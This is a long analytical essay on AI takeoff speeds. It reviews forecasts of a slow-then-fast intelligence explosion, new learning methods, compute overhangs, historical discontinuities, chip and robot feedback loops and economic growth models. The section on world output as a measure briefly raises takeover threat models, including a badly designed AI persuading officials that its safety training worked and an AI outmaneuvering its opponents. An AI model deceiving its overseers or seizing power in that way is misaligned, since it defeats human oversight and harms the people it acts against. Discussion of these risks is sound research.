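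Falling returns could also prevent the fast phase from starting, if r is already below 1 when AI takes over the research. The slow phase makes this more likely, because people and weaker AI use up easy gains first. In Davidson and Houlden's estimate, each tenfold improvement in software lowers r by 0.17. One more tenfold improvement before AI took over would lower their median from 1.2 to 1.03, and a second would take it below 1.

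## Could a new kind of AI start the fast phase?

Estimates of r come from improvements to existing kinds of software, so they are a poor guide to kinds that nobody has invented yet. A new learning method would bring easy gains of its own, and could start a fast phase even after progress on the old methods had slowed.

The idea has three main versions. In one, general intelligence has a threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. In another, an AI's abilities suddenly start to carry over to fields it never trained in. In the last, a new method replaces language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots.

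### The step from chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees is also an argument for a threshold, because evolution had little time to make their brains different. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, stresses that people reshaped the planet with a single brain design. It evolved for life on the African savannah, and people later used it, unchanged, to invent farming, science, computers and rockets.

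If a small change to a brain made that much difference, a small change to an AI might too. During the slow phase, AI would be useful but below the threshold. An ordinary improvement, such as a larger training run, could then happen to push one system past it and start the fast phase.

The comparison doesn't show how fast things would go afterwards, since people needed many thousands of years to get from stone tools to rockets. A forecast of a sudden leap also depends on the claim that AI can think faster than people and copy itself. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky expected the leap to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

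Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. In an interview, he suggested that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might conceivably beat people at both. If so, developers who aim at reasoning should get useful reasoning long before they match a human brain, and its effects would arrive gradually. Others add that evolution selected for intelligence only occasionally. When it briefly selected strongly for intelligence in our ancestors, intelligence grew quickly but without a jump. AI developers have aimed at useful intelligence all along, so they have no similar change of target ahead of them.

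People on the other side draw the opposite lesson from the same fact, though one case from biology can't settle the question. If evolution produced people without selecting strongly for intelligence, then human-level intelligence may be easier to reach than it looks. Developers might get there through a few discoveries, each of which suddenly lets them make much better use of the chips they already have.

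### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a related prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* in 2022. He wrote that at some point, one team's AI will begin to work well far outside the situations it trained on. He called this moment a "sharp left turn". Soares predicted that the AI will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He argued that it won't need training in its most impressive feats, just as evolution didn't have to breed rocket engineers before people could reach the moon.

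Soares's main premise is that AI systems are drawn toward good thinking as they are trained. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure lies behind all of them, much as the same few rules of arithmetic apply whatever people are adding. In his account, a system that developers push far enough will eventually learn these general lessons, and this triggers the fast phase. The AI doesn't have to improve itself for this to happen, just as people outdo every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares gives no figure for the speed, but he describes the leap as happening in a single stroke.

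As evidence, Soares points out that people, using machines, far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry. These are odd examples for his purpose, because people had modern brains for a very long time before they had aircraft. The sudden improvement therefore owes at least as much to accumulated knowledge as to a sudden change in how individual minds work. Soares mentions the objection that culture gave people their power, but declines to argue the point. The objection is serious because AI that learns from human writing already has much of that culture and would not get the same boost from it again.

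The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares said that his mind could be changed by a technical understanding of intelligence, or by AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, though he couldn't specify the levels. He admitted that most of the advance evidence he expected had already arrived, so skeptics would probably stay skeptical until it was too late. He also expected developers' safety training to fail at the turn. Byrnes reviews that claim in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and ends up mostly pessimistic.

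### A replacement for language models

Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, has given the most detailed forecast of a new method. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His evidence for this core is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The design of the whole brain also has to fit into a small genome. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, and no simulation based on them does anything very useful.

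According to Byrnes, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them good quickly but limits how good they can become. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, an earlier post, contains a similar argument: a model that perfectly simulates human writers still doesn't simulate anyone smarter, and getting it to do so is likely to be slow. Brains don't need text to imitate. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a language model trained without grammatical text would never produce any.

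A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding from nothing. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that also started from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. He expects that nearly all the difficulty of developing a brain-like AI will likewise come before its abilities impress anyone.

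He therefore thinks that once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards general AI, superintelligence will need perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research, compared with the millions he attributes to AI 2027. It would arrive within about two years at most, and a single training run might get there within a week. Training a system to adult human level would take a couple of weeks on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. The fast phase would start with an insight, probably from researchers playing with small experimental models. He guesses that it is 5 to 25 years away, "but who knows really".

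Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on AI adding to the research effort. Byrnes instead expects the research to become much easier, which would produce a sharp takeoff even if people did all the work. He thinks self-improving AI would shorten the takeoff only a little, because it would already be extremely capable by the time it could help.

These estimates are less independent than they look. The computing estimate rests on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, and the research estimate rests mainly on the simple core. The brain shows that some learning method can produce general intelligence without a huge design, but not that this method would run on a graphics card or that the final stage of research would be short. One objection, from a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, is that the core of modern language models is also simple enough to explain in 30 pages, yet the models still took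 years of work to reach their current abilities.

Byrnes expects the new AI to arrive in a world much like today's, apart from better chips and cheaper, more common language models. This scenario is close to the usual fast takeoff. His argument leads to a slow-then-fast takeoff only if older kinds of AI transform the world first. He considers a case like this, in which moderately capable general AI spreads around the world for five years, and thinks this would make little difference, because the superintelligence that came next could still outbid or crush everything before it.

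### The overhang

The slow phase could make such a switch more abrupt by building up an overhang, a stock of resources that a new method could use at once. Chips are the clearest example. Davidson and Houlden estimate that learning as efficiently as a person would be a 10,000-fold improvement. If somebody found a method that did this, the chips for one large training run could train 10,000 of the new systems instead.

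The longer the slow phase lasts, the more computing power would be available when a new method arrives. If the world's computing power doubles every year, there would be eight times as much after three years as at the start, and about 1,000 times as much after ten. The delay would give people longer to prepare, but the first jump could be far bigger.

Scott Alexander (2026) makes the point about chips in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using the history of language models. ChatGPT came five years after the invention of the transformer, the design behind these models. Developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they wouldn't have to again. If someone invented a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain.

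Money, data and software could add to the overhang. By the end of a long slow phase, companies would already have connected AI to their accounts, files and machines, so a lab could use the same connections for a new system without waiting for customers to sign up. Byrnes also describes a "neuroscience overhang" of some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which developers could search for tricks once they understood in broad outline how the brain works.

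The slow phase could also hide the new method. A young method will struggle to attract attention or money until it does something language models can't. They can already do a lot, and the more they improve, the more a new method must do to get noticed. Progress that was gradual in the laboratory could then look abrupt to everyone else.

But a slow phase would also use up opportunities that a later AI could exploit. Companies would take the easy profits, bid up the price of chips and secure their computers against attack. Christiano hopes that safe AI would use up such opportunities before a dangerous AI could. Byrnes replies that a much smarter system would find plenty that weaker ones had missed. Neither can measure how much would be left. The case for an overhang in chips is stronger, because a laboratory can move its own chips from an old model to a new one whether or not they were idle.

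The overhang matters only if the new method needs much less computing power than is available. If the first version needed nearly all of that power, further progress would depend on the supply of chips, as it does now.

### Would crude versions come first?

Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of anything usually comes first, and this argument applies to new methods too. Early versions of a brain-like AI might learn badly and forget a lot, then improve over years. Matthew Barnett described a continuous takeoff as one in which each AI is only slightly better than those before it, and no single system is more powerful than all earlier projects together. Progress could still be fast. His example was a family of image-generating programs that improved greatly in a few years, although no paper was far ahead of the previous one.

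Readers asked Barnett about AlphaGo, which seemed to leap ahead of earlier Go programs. He agreed that it probably had, and guessed that this was because DeepMind had spent much more on Go than anyone else. He expected smaller funding gaps for AI that makes money. This is reasonable for AI as a whole, but less so for an obscure branch of it. If language models receive nearly all the funding, one laboratory could suddenly multiply the budget of a neglected method.

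Byrnes accepts that crude versions will exist, but thinks they will be too weak to matter. He argues that progress after that would be smooth only if some obstacle held back an already impressive system and took hundreds of person-years to remove. He can't think of one, but that isn't strong evidence that none exists, because researchers often discover obstacles only when they reach them.

The reply to *Foom & Doom 1* suggests another way for the change to be gradual. Developers could combine the new method with language models, or let it rely more on imitating people than brains do. The result would be useful early on, so the new method would not seem irrelevant for long. A laboratory would have good reason to try this, since it would already own the language models.

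### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked at how often technologies have jumped ahead of their past trends. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs, and measures each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That is a hundred years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

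They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps that Katja Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history*, and several of these events involved a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they first did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Nuclear weapons combined a threshold with new physics and a huge rise in spending. Weight for weight,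 explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were over 2,000 times as powerful as the best of them.

Other cases had little to do with new principles. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 19th century, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer thought a ship that large was worth building. How far it was ahead of the trend depends heavily on which trend is assumed. It was about 400 years ahead of steady growth in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fitted the earlier ships better.

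About a third of the trends, 12 out of 38, had a large and robust jump. The researchers treat that share as a loose upper bound because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It also isn't the chance of a jump in AI, since some of the trends span thousands of years. On average, a trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes, for comparison, that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard, which gives a share of 8%.

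The low rate also doesn't rule out smaller jumps that could matter. AI moves so fast that a jump worth five years of progress could transform the world, and the study wouldn't have counted it. The two AI trends it examined had no jump of even ten years, though the researchers had only two earlier years of data for image recognition.

A slow-then-fast takeoff needs a lasting change of pace more than a single leap, and the study recorded several such changes. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of a new class of materials and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, but it never jumped ten years ahead of a straight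 line through all the records. A new mechanism can therefore greatly speed up a trend without a visible leap at the start. AI Impacts didn't set out to count such changes, so there is no base rate for them.

### If language models stall

Alexander argues that general intelligence could come soon even if language models never reach it, though people who doubt language models often conclude that it must be far off. Lindy's law is a crude rule of thumb, but it's enough to support his point. It says that something which has lasted for some time has an even chance of lasting that long again. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so it had an even chance of lasting nine more years. By the same rule, there was a 25% chance that an equally important invention would come within three years. If AI needs a change as big as deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks that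 took off around 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

The skeptics disagree about how large a change AI needs. As Alexander describes them, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks the first general AI may still use deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects to combine deep learning with something else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that firms make little use of AI outside coding because it lacks important abilities, and he expects real general AI within a decade or two. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* notes that neuroscience, an old field, still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. If language models fall short, the commenter sees no reason to expect something much better within five or ten years.

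Alexander doesn't expect a new method to start a fast phase. In the past, he writes, new methods took over when the old ones stopped turning more computing power into better results. If language models stop improving, he expects laboratories to spend a few confused months trying alternatives, after which progress will continue from the same place at the same rate. He and Byrnes both expect the chips to be available, but they disagree about whether a new method would get about as much out of them as language models did, or vastly more. Byrnes has the stronger argument on one point, because different learning methods can follow quite different curves of performance against computing power. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long run of small improvements in language models comes from their dependence on data and chips, so brain-like AI wouldn't need to repeat it.

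Another of Byrnes's critics put the chance of his most extreme scenario at about 3%. In it, a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. The critic thought a smaller jump was more likely. Their rough guesses were 10% for a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and about 20% for one at some point before extreme superintelligence. They also took the huge investment in AI as about two-to-one evidence against the older sudden-takeoff view, which hadn't predicted it.

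Some of that extra probability comes from AI doing more of the research. Language models might invent the method that replaces them, which would make it part of an intelligence explosion already under way. Byrnes doubts they will, because he expects them to remain tools like a search engine. If he is wrong, the explosion could continue past the point where language models stop improving.

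## Could chips, factories and robots start a fast phase of their own?

A software intelligence explosion must run on existing chips. If it stalled for lack of them, or never started, AI could still speed up its own progress by improving the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops: AI can write better software for AI, design better chips, or help to build more chip factories. An explosion could use the first loop, the first two, or all three. Forethought calls one that uses all three a "full-stack" intelligence explosion.

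*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the chip loop already exists in a weak form, since better chips power better tools for designing chips.

### Delays and limits

A better training method can help with an experiment the same week, but a better chip takes months to manufacture and then helps only as fast as data centers install it. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year and a new design is ten times as fast as the old one. After a year, half the chips are new and total computing power has grown 11-fold, compared with twofold under the old design. New chip factories usually take years to build, and the firms that supply their machines would have to expand too.

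The slower loops are far from their physical limits. Heat and the size of atoms limit how good a chip can be, while energy limits how many can run. AI uses well under 1% of the energy people consume, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people consume. On those figures, people could run about a million times as many chips before using all that sunlight, even if chips never became more efficient. Forethought estimates that the three loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That is a guess about what physics allows, and people might stop far short of it.

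More chips wouldn't necessarily mean bigger AI models. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper on an Epoch AI economic model, cites research suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ arithmetic operations. Past that point, extra chips might mostly run more copies of the same AI.

Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can do so together. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.8% through better software and 0.3% through better chips. Either loop alone would fade, but together they return 1.1% for every 1%, so progress accelerates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of such loops and include an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they fully automate software research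 and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Real growth couldn't reach a singularity, for the reason Ord gives, since nobody can build a chip factory in almost no time. But the result shows that automating a little hardware research might be enough to sustain a software loop that would fade on its own.

### Robots that build robots

Chip factories need buildings, power and raw materials, so the full-stack loop depends on how fast industry as a whole can expand. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides that expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates that such a system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology.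 In the third, tiny machines that build things atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks.

Ten doublings would turn a million robots into about a billion. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten weeks at one doubling a week.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for industry than for software. One reason to think so is that software needs new discoveries to keep improving, whereas a robot factory only has to build another like itself. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economists' models and find that automating production alone would greatly speed up growth, provided machines could copy themselves.

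Real factories give some idea of the starting pace. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* looks at past surges in demand, such as mobilization for the Second World War, and finds that the most comparable ones made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. With a similar surge, output of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and output of more established types every 10 to 16 months. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, sometimes as little as six, and more than two years in most Western countries.

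These doubling times are close to Forethought's one year, but doubling is easier for today's robot makers because they buy motors, metals and chips from a vastly larger economy. Once robots made up much of the economy, the mines, power stations and chip plants would have to double as well, and the slowest of them would limit how fast robots could double.

Skeptics also question the mathematics. In the simplest models, full automation makes output proportional to the stock of machines, so doubling the machines doubles output and growth never slows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls this a knife-edge condition. If output is proportional to the stock raised to a power even slightly below one, returns diminish and explosive growth eventually ends.

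This is correct for the very long run, but the stock can grow a great deal before then. If output rises with the 0.95 power of the stock, and the economy reinvests a constant share of it, a thousandfold expansion lowers the stock's growth rate by only about 30%. With a power of 0.9, the same expansion halves the growth rate. Limited land and ores could push the power lower still, so natural resources are a better reason for doubt than the knife edge.

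### Possible orders of events

The loops could speed up in several orders, and slow-then-fast is only one of the possible results.

| Order | What happens first | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Software first, then hardware | AI takes over software research and progress jumps | Improved chips and factories take over as software gains run out |
| Slow software, then new chips | AI does the research, but each gain is harder to find than the last | A large increase in computing power starts the fast phase |
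| Fast, stalled, then fast again | Software improves quickly and reaches a limit | Progress waits for hardware, then resumes |
| Everything together | AI speeds up software, chips and factories a little more each year | Growth accelerates without a clear switch |

For the stalled case, suppose AI takes over software research and makes AI software 100 times as efficient within six months, after which improvements almost stop. The AI has also designed a chip ten times as fast, but filling the data centers with it takes until month 24. The number of AI workers therefore stays at 100 times its starting level for 18 months, and many people would conclude during that time that the takeoff was over. The new chips then raise the number to 1,000 times its starting level. They also allow larger experiments, which may reveal software improvements that nobody could have found without them.

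This example has two switches, one when AI replaces human researchers and another when new hardware replaces software as the source of progress. A third could follow if robots replaced the people who build the factories. The second fast phase might also be slower than the first, for example if software doubled every month and industry every year. Even then, industry would be growing far faster than any economy does today.

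### What Epoch's economic model predicts

The GATE model simulates a feedback loop between investment and automation. The world spends part of its output on chips and on research into better chips and software. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and the remaining chips run "digital workers" to perform those tasks. Output rises, which pays for more chips. In Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), economic growth during automation reaches 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, over roughly a decade.

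Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth accelerates in the model. It can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when AI can do 50 to 70%. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that developers capture little of the benefit of their research, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that displaced workers never find other jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about the same as the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century.

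Growth that fast depends on automation continuing. The default bottleneck strength corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61. With that elasticity, the formula for bottleneck tasks implies that automating 30% of the work can raise effective labor at most 2.5-fold. If automation stopped there, growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in about five years.

The model can't show whether a takeoff would be abrupt, because the user chooses that through settings such as the "FLOP gap". This gap is how much more computing power full automation takes than the start of automation. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a gap of 10,000 times would take four years to cross and a gap of 100 times would take two.

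GATE also treats physical and mental tasks alike and assumes AI can do both without robots, which makes its predicted growth too fast. Holding technology outside AI fixed has the opposite effect. A software intelligence explosion is practically impossible in the model, because it would require the whole economy to grow by more than about 1,000% a year.

Its default results are also far from reality. They include growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion pledged for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho couldn't fully explain the gap. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* had a median forecast of only 3.5% annual US growth even if AI progressed rapidly, a scenario they gave a 14% chance.

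After full automation, growth in GATE stops accelerating and levels off at a higher rate. The economist Robin Hanson believes similar shifts from one steady growth rate to another have happened before.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of exponential growth described the estimates well. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison, although brain size isn't economic output.

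| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next mode sped up by as much as one of these, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the transition barely affects growth until 2041. Within the next six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

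In this picture, the fast mode exists inside the slow one long before it is noticeable in the totals. The number of scientific journals, for example, doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Suppose an economy doubles every 20 years, and a new sector that starts as a thousandth of it doubles every year. Total growth is 3.6% in the first year and about 6% after five years. By the middle of the eleventh year, the new sector is as large as the rest of the economy and total growth is over 50%. Each sector grows at a constant rate throughout, and total growth rises because the new sector becomes a larger share of the economy.

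Hanson suggests that faster growth modes don't appear earlier because each may need an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Automated industry could fit this pattern, since a robot factory can't copy itself until robots can do every essential job in it.

### Looking for sudden doublings

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) is the source of Kokotajlo's two possible precedents for a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The less certain one, a doubling of output between 10,000 and 4000 BC, depends on an extrapolation from earlier records. Output grew by $0.6 billion in roughly the last 15,000 years of those records. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that rate. AI Impacts therefore thought it unlikely that output had doubled in 24,000 years, four times the length of the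 later doubling. There is also a note from May 2020 that the spreadsheet used for the search is "temporarily wrong".

The search and Hanson's paper aren't independent, because both rely mainly on Brad DeLong's output figures. For most of history, DeLong derived those figures from population estimates by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income. Hanson's series has only 54 points, and he replaced the oldest ones with two estimates based largely on genetics. Data this sparse can show that growth sped up around the start of farming, but not whether the change took a century or several thousand years.

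### What two transitions can support

The farming and industrial transitions partly resemble the proposed one. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who produced more output and ideas. That loop weakened when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them. But the earlier transitions spread through whole societies over many generations, and neither involved workers whose abilities engineers could improve month to month.

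The speed of past transitions is also a weak guide to the speed of the next one. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, says that each transition took less time than output had taken to double at some earlier point. Since output now takes about 15 years to double by his count, the next transition might take less than 15 years, which could mean 14 years or two days. Extrapolating from the ratios between the post's rounded doubling times of 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years gives a next doubling time of about 3 to 12 weeks, instead of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

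Hanson's original range, which he called "remarkably precise", comes from only three ratios. Even if the next ratio came from the same distribution, it would have only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and the largest. Without the brain data, there are two ratios and the chance is one in three. In the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

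The model has also made inaccurate forecasts. Using data up to 1900, Hanson's preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the 20th century, but it grew 37-fold. A version he liked less, with four modes instead of three, predicted 35-fold. His figures imply growth of 5 to 6% a year by 2020, midway between the farming and industrial rates, but the world economy has grown by only about 3% a year.

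It isn't clear that history has separate growth modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says the modern speedup could be a new mode or part of one continuous acceleration. Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, but it uses eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola uses two or three.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues only that it would be a mistake to rule out another large increase in the growth rate, because growth has become much faster over the course of history and nobody fully understands why. This argument gives no date for the increase and no reason to expect it to be sudden.

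## Why is the scenario hard to specify?

In the invented example, world output doubles over four years, and then one system goes from human level to far beyond it within a week. Even with these numbers specified, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's, and small changes to the numbers can reverse either label.

Christiano's label also depends on how quickly output responds to the leap, which the example leaves out. Two versions with identical years before the leap can get different labels. In the first, output keeps growing at 19% a year for another 18 months, while firms work out how to use the new system, and then doubles in three months. The first one-year doubling starts about eight months after the leap, when the four-year doubling is already complete, so the takeoff is slow. In the second, output doubles in the three months straight after the leap, so the first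 one-year doubling starts almost ten months before the leap. Output has grown by only about 78% in the four years up to that point, assuming growth of 3% a year before the slow phase, so the takeoff is fast.

The table starts from the version with the 18-month delay and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Christiano's test | Bostrom's clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | Fast |
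| Output grows 15% a year in the slow phase | Fast | Fast |
| Output doubles straight after the leap | Fast | Fast |
| The leap takes six months | Slow | Moderate |
| The leap takes three weeks | Slow | Between fast and moderate |
| People date human level nine months earlier | Slow | Moderate |

Output doubles in four years if it grows 19% a year and multiplies by 1.75 if it grows 15% a year, but people living through it would hardly notice the difference. Bostrom's classes of takeoff speed also leave a gap between days and months. Gopal Sarma, who used nearly the same ranges for "hard" and "soft" takeoffs in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017), wrote that there is no precise boundary between them.

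Davidson's scale can rate the start of the slow phase as faster than the first doubling after the leap. If growth jumps from 3% to 19% when the slow phase begins, the doubling time falls from about 23 years to four, a ratio of nearly 6, which is well into the range he calls fast. The first doubling after the leap takes about 20 months, a ratio of only 2.4, although later doublings could be much shorter.

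### Is world output the right measure?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that people pay too much attention to output, and that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both that point and faster growth, but each may depend on different abilities and follow them after a different delay. He compares using output to forecast AI with using global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

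AI could take much longer to speed up the whole economy than to gain political influence. To speed up the economy, firms would have to design new products, build factories and run AI more cheaply than the workers it replaces. A single system that advises a political faction could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth the money. A badly designed AI might not need to seize power, only to convince the people in charge that its safety training had worked, when plenty of respected people already thought so. In a cold war, governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so economic output would hardly reflect what it could do.

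Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up only around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and Christiano objected to it. Christiano also told him that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms can use them in the months or years before much better versions arrive. This argument is more convincing for software than for houses or medicines, which need permits.

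Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in the period before the point of no return: smaller AI failures give warning of larger ones, the leading systems differ from one another, many people are worried about AI, several projects share the lead, and the world is already strange and changing fast. He accepts that nobody can score these conditions precisely, but he would rather sharpen this definition than use an exact one that leaves out what matters.

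A takeoff can be slow by Kokotajlo's conditions but fast by Christiano's test, or the reverse. In Kokotajlo's example of the first case, there have been plenty of warnings, everyone is alarmed and many projects compete, but new products take years to reach the economy, so growth eventually jumps from 3% to 300% a year. In his example of the reverse, a government takes over the country's big computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmaneuvers its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

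The invented example clearly meets the last of the five conditions, since the world economy has never grown by 19% a year. It leaves open whether anyone is worried or anything has gone wrong yet.

### When AI's output triples every year

Even if output is a fair measure, AI's share of it can stay small until very late. Suppose people's output grows by 3% a year, AI's output triples every year, and total output is the sum of the two. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces about as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI's output is a little over 1% of people's. Total output grows by 6%, 10%, 23% and 52% in those four years, then by 100% in the next. It more than doubles over the four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, but nearly two-thirds of that increase comes in the fourth year.

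If AI's output quadruples every year instead, total output grows by only about 67% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast. The takeoff changes from slow to fast when AI's output grows a little over 3.2-fold a year, and nobody can forecast AI's growth accurately enough to know which side of that threshold it will fall on.

Christiano later raised his odds of a takeoff that counts as fast by his own test from 30% to 40 or 50%, nearly all of it in futures close to the boundary between slow and fast. Over the same period, his odds of an abrupt leap from an ordinary world, which is what people usually mean by a fast takeoff, fell below 10%.

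The sum also assumes that AI and people simply replace each other. If each makes the other more productive, AI adds more to output early on and the takeoff is slower. Christiano estimated a perhaps 30% chance that AI's trouble with long tasks would by itself make a takeoff clearly slow. One critic replied that, because of bottlenecks, AI and people would raise each other's productivity so little that forecasters could ignore the effect.

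World output is also an average of very different things. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100, half of it for things AI can make and half for things it can't. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs about $50, so the same money buys only 10% more baskets after a further thousandfold drop in price. But if statisticians keep revising the basket and people keep spending half their money on the cheaper goods, output rises about 3-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. Christiano thought it fairly likely that some plausible measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how they value AI research compared with other mental work.

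Measuring AI's ability avoids these problems but creates others. Sarma argues that takeoff speed should mean how fast AI becomes more intelligent, regardless of what people see happening around them. He adds that if the AI is well designed, a hard takeoff might even disrupt the world less than a soft one, because a more intelligent system would act with more care and insight. But intelligence has no agreed unit. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* asked whether doubling how many square roots a computer can work out in a given time makes it twice as smart, or only smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

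In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would measure. Christiano suggested how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how fast results improve at constant spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool" to know, but he wasn't sure it mattered for anything important.

### The trouble with the word "slow"

The LessWrong writer Raemon complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that after seven years people were still using "slow" for a takeoff that might be faster than a "fast" one. He thought the term had wasted a lot of time in arguments, and worried that policymakers new to the subject would take it to mean that powerful AI was further off. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". He would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous",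 but doubted that people would use such long words.

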